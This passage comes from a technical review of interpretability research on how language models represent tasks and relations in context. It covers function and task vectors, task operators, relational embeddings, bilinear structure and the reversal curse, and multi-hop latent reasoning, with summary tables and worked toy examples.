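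*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) made larger changes to the prompts. It presented seven relations, including antonyms and plurals but not capitals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. A relation's function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped more by question type than by relation.

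The researchers then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation but little on the format. For every pair of their 1,050 prompts, they measured how similar each head's two outputs were. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for pairs with the same relation, whatever the format. They added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector. In all four models tested, the top five heads for concept vectors included none of the top five for function vectors.

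To compare the effects, they mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended the prompt with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B would normally translate the word. The researchers added vectors for antonyms and recorded which token gained the most probability:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
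| Open questions in French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is the start of "sucré", French for "sugary". The function vector from French prompts kept both the relation and the language. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly reproduced the bracket that starts each answer. A capitals vector from French prompts might likewise favour "Le Caire" over "Cairo".

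Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors are most useful. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows but cannot introduce one. They are therefore better evidence that a model represents a relation independently of format than that the model uses this representation to perform the task.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that vectors transferred well between templates, which seems to contradict the finding on formats. It used eight templates for each of 12 tasks. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.67 when the vector and the test used the same template and 0.63 when they used different ones. But all the templates were in English, and none changed the answer to a letter in brackets. Each also named its task, with a word such as "capital" or "antonym", so the test text already specified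 the relation. These conditions make transfer easier, because the vector may only need to make the model answer promptly.

### Finding the heads without testing each one

Todd and colleagues' ranking requires a lot of computation. In GPT-J, they measured the effects of 448 heads on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, which makes 201,600 replacements. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers a criterion that requires less computation, based on how unusual a head's behaviour is.

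They first run the model once over a large body of text and record, for each head, how strongly one vocabulary token attends to another on average. From this they can predict what the head will add in a new prompt, given only which tokens the prompt contains. If z is the head's actual output and ẑ is the prediction, the head's deviation is

D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

The deviation is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The prediction does not depend on the order of the tokens, so "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago" gives the same ẑ when its capitals are swapped. Any information about which capital belongs to which country must therefore be in the difference, z − ẑ. In this respect, the average serves the same purpose as the shuffled prompts.

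For a given task, Adler and colleagues select the heads with the largest deviations and use the differences as the function vector. They report accuracy comparable to Todd and colleagues' selection, from a single run of the model on as little as one prompt. A head can also deviate for other reasons, such as tracking position, so a large deviation does not by itself show that the head carries the task.

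### Where in the prompt does the vector form?

Each further example gives a model more evidence that the task is to give capitals. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the usable task vector nevertheless appears only at certain tokens, rather than building up steadily and staying available throughout the prompt.

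They worked mainly with Gemma 3 models and used prompts in which each country follows "Q:" and each capital follows "A:". They extracted task vectors with Hendel and colleagues' method, but from several positions: the letters "Q" and "A", the colon after each, and the line break between them. For most tasks, only the vector from the colon just before the answer worked in a prompt without examples, and vectors from the other positions gave accuracy close to zero.

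Yet after the first complete example, a linear classifier could use the state at any of these tokens to tell which of 14 tasks the prompt showed, with almost perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary, such as countries in one prompt and verbs in another, could explain some of this accuracy, but it stayed high among tasks with the same vocabulary. So even if a classifier can tell from a hidden state that a prompt is about capitals, that state won't necessarily make the model give capitals.

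More examples made the vector at the final colon more effective for 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even after 32 examples, the vectors for these tasks recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which one vector at one token may not capture.

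A similar limit appears in tasks with several parts. When a prompt asked for different operations on successive words, the vector at the colon usually produced only the first answer. The representations for the later parts formed at the commas before those answers, but inserting only the states from the commas did not restore the later parts either. The full instructions therefore seem to be spread over several tokens.

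### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf's main result is that, contrary to expectation, adding a vector can steer a model to the right answer even when the logit lens cannot find that answer in the model's hidden states at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a capitals vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital with an accuracy of up to 0.88, while the lens had the capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. Steering worked where the lens failed in ten of the study's 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in only three.

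Unlike those of Todd and colleagues, each of Nadaf's vectors is the average hidden state over 15 prompts with examples minus the average over 15 prompts without them. Nadaf applied the lens to the model's states before adding any vector, so the main comparison is between what the model can do with an added vector and what the lens can decode without one. Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the vectors themselves. Even for vectors with an accuracy above 0.9, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments and almost never correct answers.

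Differences in scoring probably explain some of the gap for capitals. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored on the capital's first token at the very next position. Even when Nadaf applied the lens to the steered model, it ranked the capital in its top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer, including the last, where the lens gives the model's own scores for the next token. This is hard to reconcile with steering's accuracy of 0.88 unless the steered model usually wrote something else first, such as "the city of".

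The lens can also fail when the information is present. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network on the unsteered states, with a control to exclude answers the network could get by guessing common words, and found usable information in five of the ten combinations. One was capitals in Llama, where the right token was in the network's top ten for 40% of countries. No method in the study could read the other five. A vector can therefore steer a model even when the vector doesn't contain the answer and the unembedding can't read the answer from the state the vector acts on. We would expect this if the vector specifies a task and later layers carry it out.

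## How can adding one vector make a model apply a mapping?

The function vector for capitals is the same whether the text is about France or Kenya, but the model outputs "Paris" for France and "Nairobi" for Kenya, so another part of the model must combine the vector with information about the country.

### Two limits on addition

Suppose a model reads its answer from a state s with a matrix W, and nothing nonlinear happens in between. Adding a vector v gives

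W(s + v) = Ws + Wv

The term Wv does not contain s, so it changes the score of each answer by the same amount for every subject. For example, these scores make a model repeat its input:

| Input | Score for "hot" | Score for "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 3 |

A fixed shift v cannot produce opposites instead, because it would have to raise "cold" by more than 2 points relative to "hot" for the first input and raise "hot" by more than 2 points relative to "cold" for the second.

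A fixed shift can still be useful. If France's state already gives high scores to "Paris" and "euro", and Kenya's to "Nairobi" and "shilling", adding a vector that raises the scores of all capitals will make "Paris" the top answer for France and "Nairobi" the top answer for Kenya. But the vector cannot raise one capital's score relative to another's for France without doing the same for Kenya.

Todd and colleagues give a second argument, based on antonyms. If adding v turned every word into its antonym, adding it twice would return the original word, so v would have to be zero, as with marriage. Yet adding a nonzero function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms. After the prompt 'The word "x" means', adding this vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

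The second argument depends on a word having the same vector as an input and as an answer, which is not generally true in a transformer. The first argument does not depend on this, so for a task like antonyms, the rest of the network has to turn the added vector into an operator.

### From a vector to an operator

Attention can do this by multiplying the vector by the subject. A head's attention to the subject depends on the product Qx · Ks, where x is the last token's state and s is the subject's. Adding v to x changes this product to

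Q(x + v) · Ks = Qx · Ks + Qv · Ks

The last term is a product of v and s, so the same vector has different effects on different subjects. v can also change how much each head takes from the subject. This changes the weighted sum of head matrices that acts on s, much as a relation's vector selects a matrix in the tensor network.

An MLP can do something similar with a gate. In Ravfogel and colleagues' proof, the MLP erases the coordinates that encode the answers to other relations. If v determines which coordinates the MLP erases, it also determines which matrix the MLP applies.

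*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a related mechanism in a small transformer that takes sequences from Markov chains as input. These are random processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one. An attention layer averages information over the sequence, and this average is nearly the same vector for long sequences from the same chain. An MLP then combines this average, which serves as a task vector, with information about the current symbol.

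Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors to large models is effective in early and middle layers but has almost no effect near the end. If the model only carried the vector forward and added it to the output, adding it at a late layer should work just as well. They conclude, partly from this, that nonlinear computations in the middle layers execute the task.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained a vector for each task by adjusting it until the model gave the right answers. Across seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, trained vectors added at the middle layer averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 38% for extracted task vectors and 37% for function vectors. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect when added at late layers. The unembedding mapped the late vectors to words related to the task and the early ones to unrelated words. Extracted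 vectors may therefore fail at late layers partly because of how researchers obtain them.

The trained vectors acted mainly through attention heads. If a head's matrix is M, adding a trained vector v at the last token adds a multiple of Mv to what the head takes from that token. Summing these transformed vectors over the later heads and adding the result to the model in place of v restored much of the gain in accuracy. Removing the most influential 10% of heads lowered accuracy far more than removing a random 10%.

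They then fitted a matrix to predict how a vector changes the last-layer state, assuming that the change is the same for every input. A vector reconstructed from this matrix worked about as well as the original at most layers. The task was to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", so the vector only had to raise both labels above all other words, and the model's own state could determine which of the two scored higher. A linear readout allows this kind of shift, so the result does not show that a vector can produce antonyms without a nonlinear step.

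Another test suggests that the labels matter a lot. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second dataset with the same labels, but at most 1.3% on five other tasks.

### When plain addition works

For some tasks, training can arrange the representations so that addition is enough. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, analyse a one-layer transformer in which each word's vector has one part for its kind and another for its identity within a task. As an illustration, let the first coordinate measure how strongly a word is marked as a capital, and let the second identify the country:

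- France is (0.1, 1) and Paris is (1, 1).
- Japan is (0.1, −1) and Tokyo is (1, −1).

The task vector for capitals is (1, 0). A word's score is the dot product of the state with that word's vector, rescaled to length 1:

| State | Score for "France" | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| France plus the task vector, (1.1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.48 | 0.07 |

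Adding the vector changes the top word from the country itself to "Paris". The vector raises the scores of "Paris" and "Tokyo" by the same amount, about 0.7, and "Paris" ranks higher because it shares the second coordinate with France. This resembles the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick observed in GPT-2, which Bu and colleagues designed their theory to explain.

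They prove that the kind of training text determines whether the model learns a clean task vector. In their question-and-answer sentences, a word such as "capital" names the task, and none of the words before the country gives any information about the particular answer. A model trained on such sentences learns to extract the task vector with almost nothing else mixed in, and its error can become arbitrarily small, even when it is tested on lists of word pairs.

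Training directly on lists of word pairs works less well. The pairs contain features of particular answers, and the model learns to mix some of these features into its task vector. As a result, the model's error stays above a fixed level, which was 0.2 in simulation.

The proof requires perpendicular vectors for different concepts, many training examples and little noise. Each task also has only two possible identities, such as France and Japan in the illustration. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-token answers. Their result explains how addition can work when the subject's vector already identifies the answer, but it does not cover antonyms or other tasks that need a product.

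### Is a task vector a single example?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example made by combining the examples in the prompt. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

Each prompt in their setting contains pairs of vectors that follow a rule y = Ax, where the matrix A is random and the model has to infer it from the pairs. An empty token stands for the arrow between x and y. The researchers show that such a model can solve the problem by forming two weighted sums at an arrow:

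x\* = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

y\* = β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + βₙyₙ

Because the rule is linear, y\* = Ax\*, so the combined pair is a correct example of the rule even though it never appeared in the prompt.

For a new input x, one layer of linear attention multiplies each example's y by the dot product of that example's x with the new one, then adds the results. Leaving out a constant factor, this gives

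prediction = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)

If the model has only the task vector, the sum has one term:

prediction = y\*(x\* · x)

The prediction is a multiple of y\* for every input, so the corresponding matrix has rank one, while a prompt with n examples can give a matrix of rank up to n. A single task vector should therefore fail on mappings of rank higher than one.

To test this, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to change the case of any letter. A rank-one matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x, because all its outputs lie on one line. This means that y = cx and x = cy for some number c, so c² must be 1.

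The researchers gave Llama-7B ten examples of each task, or a task vector extracted from ten examples:

| Task | Forward: examples | Forward: vector | Both directions: examples | Both directions: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

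With the vector, the model chose the right letter but could not determine whether it should be upper or lower case. The result for French is less clear, since the model also did poorly with all ten examples. The two exceptions were copying letters, where the vector scored 0.98, and antonyms, where it scored 0.73. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the cases y = x and y = −x.

The rank argument does not fully explain these results. Copying a whole alphabet requires a high-rank matrix, and so does reversing the sign of many different vectors. The two exceptions work for a single pair of words, but a rank-one matrix could not handle all the pairs in these tasks. Taken literally, the limit would also rule out capitals, where task vectors work well. A pretrained model already stores the capitals, so the prompt only has to indicate the task, whereas the model in the theory has to learn the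 whole mapping from the prompt.

If a task vector acts like one example, that could explain the failures without the rank limit. A single pair such as "a → A" shows only one direction, so the model cannot learn from it to reverse the rule for capital letters. But the vector would usually have to be a better example than a single word pair, because in Llama-13B a task vector with no examples did better than one ordinary example in four of five groups of tasks, with 85% against 56% for word forms.

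Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at each arrow in prompts with several examples. With four examples, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67% without a vector, 70% with one and 73% with several. This is consistent with each vector contributing information, but the gain from using several vectors instead of one is small.

### When do task vectors form?

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see when a usable task vector appears. In one task, the model had to infer a linear rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. The researchers copied a hidden state from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. In a three-layer model, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing.

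Task vectors formed when the prompt began with a placeholder token and each output directly followed its input. When an arrow separated input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the researchers found no sign of a task vector. They suggest that a pretrained model uses the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarise the task, while in a model trained from scratch the arrow is only an extra token at a fixed position.

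This may not contradict Dong and colleagues' theory, in which task vectors form at the arrows. In that theory, the vectors improve predictions only if training randomly removes tokens, because they then serve as backups for lost examples. A model trained without this removal may therefore not form them.

For linear rules, task vectors were clearest in models with about three to five layers. In deeper models, information about the task spread across layers, and no single state worked well. Vectors also tended to be clearest after about as many examples as the model needed to learn the rule, and became less usable with more examples.

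Even where vectors formed, they were often weak and mixed with information about particular inputs. Bu and colleagues' theory predicts a similar mixture when a model is trained on pairs, though the two studies used different tasks.

The researchers then added a second training objective, which rewarded the model for answering correctly from a copied state alone. In eight-layer models, copied states had been almost useless before this change, but now they worked nearly as well as the examples, as long as the chosen layer was not too early. These models also did at least as well on unfamiliar prompts, such as ones in which the rule changed partway through. A transformer can therefore keep a task in one vector, but ordinary training does not always make it do so.

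### Task operators

In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replace the single vector with many small affine maps, one for each attention head. They start from an exact description of how examples change a head's output.

Let u be the head's output when the prompt contains examples, and u′ the output if the head ignored the examples and divided all its attention among the remaining tokens. Then

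u = wu′ + b

Here w is the share of the head's attention on tokens outside the examples, and b is the weighted sum of what the head takes from the examples. If w is 0.25, u′ is (2, 0) and b is (0.5, 1), the head's output is 0.25 × (2, 0) + (0.5, 1) = (1, 1). The equation is exact because removing the examples from the softmax does not change the relative weights of the other tokens.

The examples therefore scale down what the head takes from the current question and add their own contribution. Since u′ depends on the question, the total change is not a fixed vector. For each head, the matrix is a single scaling factor, which is much simpler than an LRE's matrix, but a layer with many heads can scale each head differently.

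To estimate an operator, the researchers run the model on 32 questions, each preceded by the same eight examples, and record w and b for every head in every layer. They record separate values for each fixed token of the template, such as "Input" and the colon after it, but keep one average for the words of the question and another for the tokens the model generates. They then apply the averaged values to prompts without examples, and the operator keeps acting as the model writes its answer.

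The equation is exact for one prompt, but the averages are useful only if w and b are similar across questions. Across four models and three tasks, w varied by less than 10% of its mean at about 81% of the places measured. The vectors b for different questions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at 92% of the places measured. Operators from two separate sets of examples also agreed closely, with a correlation above 0.96 for w in every case.

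Xiong and colleagues compared operators with task vectors and function vectors on eight tasks. The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, were as follows:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 | 69 |
| Singular to plural | 0 | 65 | 54 | 75 | 83 |
| Capitalise letters | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
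| Reverse a list | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Remove duplicates from a list | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 | 91 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 19 | 26 | 22 | 51 | 61 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21 | 23 | 20 | 33 | 35 |

The operator's advantage was largest for reversing lists and for competition maths. In the two Llama models, the examples made little difference on competition maths and science, and the operator brought no consistent gain there either.

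The operator may raise scores on reasoning problems without making the model better at reasoning. The evaluation limited each answer to 512 tokens and searched it for the words "The answer is". Examples show the model the expected wording and how brief to be, and the operator may convey the same information. An operator from school maths also raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition maths from 24% to 51%, the same gain as from an operator made for competition maths. This would fit with much of the benefit coming from a shared answer format.

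### Does the advantage come from the scaling or the extra positions?

The comparison with vectors is uneven. The task vectors and function vectors acted at a single layer, while the operator acts on every layer, on the question and on the generated text. To separate these differences, the researchers limited the operator to certain tokens in Qwen3-4B:

| Where the operator acts | English to French | Reverse a list |
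|---|---|---|
| Template, question and generated tokens | 67% | 39% |
| Template and generated tokens | 67% | 9% |
| Template tokens only | 67% | 8% |
| Ordinary task vector, for comparison | 44% | 2% |

The template tokens were enough for translation, but most of the operator's success at reversing a list depended on the question's own tokens. This makes sense because each item in the reversed list depends on a different part of the input, and one instruction before the answer may not be enough to keep track of the order.

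Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the scaling factor matters. At the template tokens, they used either w alone or b alone, refitting each to work as well as possible without the other. Accuracy on all five word and list tasks fell to zero in both cases. They conclude that the scaling and the added vector are both essential.

That conclusion holds for their method, but not for vectors in general. An ordinary task vector reached 44% on translation without any scaling factor, so translation does not require one. Adding a constant to every head in every layer may fail for another reason, such as errors that build up from layer to layer. A fairer test would train a separate vector for each place where the operator acts, including the question and the generated text. If these vectors could also reverse lists, the operator's advantage would come mainly from acting in more places, not from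 its scaling factors.

### When is one vector enough?

Adding one vector can be enough when the model's own layers can already perform the mapping and the vector only has to select it. If a linear readout replaces those layers, as in an LRE, one vector is enough only when the same shift in scores works for every subject. Otherwise the readout needs a different matrix for each task, as it does for "plus 3" and "plus 4".

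There are also options between one vector and a full matrix. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions that carries most of the information about a relation. They used 34 factual relations in Llama-3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. The model's accuracy was 66% with correct examples in the prompt and 40% with disrupted ones. Copying 73 dimensions of the state from the correct prompt into the disrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5%. Copying all the other dimensions had no effect.

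Replacing this part of the state with the corresponding part from a prompt about another relation made the model give the new relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% when the same number of random directions was replaced. These results suggest that a relation may need more than one direction, but far fewer than the whole state contains.

However, Tang and colleagues copied the states at layer 30 of 32, from a prompt that asked the same question. By then, the model may already have computed the answer, so the 73 dimensions could contain "Paris" instead of an instruction to find the capital. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting their task vectors from prompts about a different subject. Copying the states from such a prompt, and at an earlier layer, would show whether the 73 dimensions represent the relation.

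## Can relation maps be chained and reversed?

The tests so far apply one relation at a time. Mathematical operators can also be chained to form new ones, and some undo others. If a model's relation maps behaved this way, applying a map from landmarks to countries and then one from countries to capitals would give the capital of the country where a landmark stands.

### What the algebra predicts

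Let R₁(s) = W₁s + b₁ take landmarks to countries, and let R₂(s) = W₂s + b₂ take countries to capitals. Applying R₂ to the output of R₁ gives

R₂(R₁(s)) = W₂W₁s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Applying one affine map after another gives a third affine map, whose matrix is the product of the two matrices. In the earlier example, France was (1, 0), and the capital map doubled the first coordinate, kept the second and added (0, 0.5). Let the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0, 7), where the third coordinate describes the tower itself, and let the country map drop that coordinate. The country map then gives (1, 0), which is France, and the capital map gives (2, 0.5), the output for Paris. One matrix with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), plus the same constant, does both steps at once.

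The map from countries to capitals and the map from capitals to countries should be inverses. If o = Ws + b, then s = W⁻¹(o − b).

The map for a symmetric relation such as "is married to" should return the original vector when applied twice, because the spouse of Ann's spouse is Ann. This requires W(Ws + b) + b = s for every s, so W² must be the identity matrix and Wb + b must be zero. For example, if W swaps two coordinates and b is (3, −3), the map takes (1, 2) to (5, −2) and then back to (1, 2).

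Some knowledge-graph models are designed to chain relations. *Modeling Relation Paths for Representation Learning of Knowledge Bases* (2015) combines the vectors for "born in city", "city in state" and "state in country" into one vector for the whole path by adding them, multiplying them or passing them through a small recurrent network. Chaining is possible because these models use the same vector for an entity whether it is the subject or the object.

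### Why the output of an LRE is not a valid input

An LRE takes a middle-layer state and returns a last-layer state. The landmark map's output is the state from which the model predicts "France", usually at a word such as "of" or "in". The capital map takes the middle-layer state at the word "France", after the early layers have added facts about the country. Both states have 4,096 coordinates in GPT-J, so a researcher can multiply the two matrices, but there is no reason to expect the product to mean anything.

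The theory of fact storage by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that a change of coordinates would not solve the problem. In their construction, extracting "France" from the Eiffel Tower's vector gives only the short code for France. The codes for Paris and French are in France's own vector, so a second extraction cannot recover them from the short code.

They prove that a network can get around this in two ways when it has to answer immediately. It can store the answers to all possible chains in the subject's vector, but with R relations and k steps there are Rᵏ of them. With 16 relations, each subject needs 256 answers for two steps and 4,096 for three. Instead, the network can look up each intermediate subject in a perceptron whose width grows with the total number of facts. A lower bound shows that size requirements of roughly this kind are unavoidable. If the network can write down the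 intermediate answer, one layer and much smaller vectors are enough, because writing "France" as a token brings back France's full vector.

### What a reversed map can recover

An exact inverse exists only if no two subjects share an object. If the Louvre is (1, 0, 4), the country map takes both it and the Eiffel Tower to (1, 0), dropping the coordinate that distinguishes them. The pseudoinverse returns (1, 0, 0), which matches neither landmark. It recovers only the part of the subject's state that affects W's output, as in the directions that Chanin and colleagues obtained by inverting LREs. Those directions contain what cities in France have in common, so they are useful for recognising such cities but not for identifying a particular one.

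The capital relation is one-to-one, so the recovered part of France's state could in principle identify the country. But the part that leads the model to "Paris" may not be the part that leads it to write "France". The successful edits by Hernandez and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they add the difference between two such parts to a complete state, which supplies everything else.

Inverting the country-to-capital LRE gives a map from the last layer to a middle layer, while the capital-to-country LRE maps from a middle layer to the last. The two cannot be compared directly because their input and output spaces differ. For the same reason, a symmetric relation's LRE cannot be applied directly to its own output.

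### Bilinear structure and the reversal curse

A language model trained on "A is the parent of B" often cannot infer that B is the child of A. This failure, called the reversal curse, concerns facts learned in training. When a prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, large models can infer unstated relationships in both directions. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that they mostly store the two links separately and combine them when a question requires it.

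In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reversal curse depends on how a model represents relations. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, the training text included all 36 facts about each family. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which the model had to infer from facts such as who is whose son.

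The researchers trained 27 transformers of about 206 million parameters from scratch, varying the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. The models trained with weak weight decay all failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some still failed while others answered almost perfectly, depending on the random starting point.

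Kim and colleagues then compared three ways of describing the relations inside a model that had escaped the curse and one that had not:

| Probe | Form | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ws + b ≈ last-layer state that predicts o | Average Jacobian over ten examples, scaled by β |
| Translational | s + v ≈ o, both from the same layer | Average difference between object and subject |
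| Bilinear | sᵀMo is near 1 for true facts and 0 for false ones, both from the same layer | Regression on 1,250 people from 125 families |

A probe that recognised the family and the relation but ignored the subject would be right a third of the time. In the model without the reversal curse, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in the middle layers, while the other two probes stayed near or below a third. All three probes did poorly in the model with the curse. Translation worked only for the husband and wife relations, which can be represented by opposite shifts.

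The linear probe's poor result counts less against LREs than it appears to. A bilinear score includes a linear map of the subject. The bilinear probe also had far more training data and compared two states from the same layer. Kim and colleagues found that using up to 500 examples did not improve the Jacobian maps, but they did not train a linear map between states in the same layer. So the experiment supports modelling relations within one layer rather than between layers at least as strongly as it supports bilinear over linear maps.

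Using a common layer for subjects and objects makes it possible to test whether multiplying relation matrices chains the relations and transposing a matrix reverses its relation. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" identified wives accurately, and the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" identified fathers. Three other products and three other transposes worked, and all did best in the layers where the bilinear probe was strongest. None of these products or transposes worked in the model with the reversal curse.

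The transposes provide little independent evidence, because for any matrix,

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

If M scores every true pair of wife and husband high and every other pair low, its transpose must do the same with the pairs reversed, and the only difference is which person the probe is used to find.

Products are more informative. To find a father by way of the mother, m, we would multiply the score for "m is the mother of s" by the score for "o is the husband of m" and add up the results over all possible mothers:

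sum over m of (sᵀM₁m)(mᵀM₂o) = sᵀM₁ (sum of mmᵀ) M₂o

The plain product M₁M₂ leaves out the sum in the middle. It gives similar answers only if that sum acts roughly like the identity matrix on the directions that matter. This depends on how the model arranges the people's vectors, and a good bilinear probe does not guarantee it.

### Do edits carry over to related facts?

Kim and colleagues also trained one layer of each model on a single new fact, that a woman had a different husband. They then asked who the new husband's wife is, who the children's father is, and who the new husband's son and daughter are. Models with and without the reversal curse almost always learned the new fact, but only those without the curse changed their answers to the related questions. The training also changed fewer unrelated facts in those models.

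Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). But the models fall largely into two groups, which can produce a high correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. The researchers did not alter the bilinear structure to test whether edits would then stop spreading, so the structure and the spread of edits could both result from whatever weight decay changed. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, while the probe was most accurate in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to come before the model has finished building the structure.

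All of these results come from small models trained only on invented families. Kim and colleagues leave open whether pretrained models contain the same structure and expect that different kinds of knowledge may have different geometries.

### Two-step recall in pretrained models

A pretrained model can sometimes answer "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without first writing "John Lennon". In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this intermediate entity, usually called the bridge entity, in LLaMA and Pythia models. They took the hidden state at "Imagine", inserted it into a prompt that makes the model describe an entity, and checked whether the model named Lennon. In LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at that position at layer 8 of 40 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer, Yoko Ono in this example, first appeared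 at the last token, around layer 17.

We would expect this order if the model applies one relation and then another. It also suggests that the second step may fail because the model identifies Lennon only after passing the layers that could look up his wife. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer back to an earlier one and ran the model from there. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is generous because the best layers were chosen afterwards, but it shows that earlier layers can sometimes use a later state as input without a map to translate it.

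In other two-step questions, no trace of the middle step appears. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied the unembedding to the states of Llama 3 3B as it solved 18 kinds of two-step task. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the answer was right. The middle step was less visible in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the final answer's unembedding row (r² = 0.65). The model seems to treat such a chain as a single relation.

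A successful map from landmarks to capitals would not be evidence of chaining, since the model may have learned that relation directly. The model may also answer a two-step question without using the first relation. Biran and colleagues tested for this by removing that relation, shortening "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of Imagine is", and excluded questions that the model still answered correctly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that fine-tuned models' success on two-step questions depended on raising the answer's probability after this kind of shortened prompt.

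Models have improved at these questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions designed to make shortcuts difficult, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Filler text after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. These results show that models can combine facts internally, but they don't show that either step is linear.

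### Making the output usable as an input

Several experiments suggest that the mismatch between outputs and inputs is an obstacle for transformers as well as for LREs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions about most of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions, but not if the second step used a fact it had only seen by itself. It represented the bridge entity correctly by layer 5, but this state had almost no similarity to the same entity's state after layer 1 when given as input (cosine −0.003).

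The researchers then made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the second half had to process its input the same way as the first. The cosine rose to 0.81. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose from near chance to 97% when the first fact had appeared in two-step training questions, and to 84% when neither fact had.

Reusing layers is not always enough to chain relations. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an ordinary looped transformer answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-step training examples. Two of three new designs that passed the bridge entity on as a token embedding answered almost all of these questions when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, this type of model improved and then got worse.

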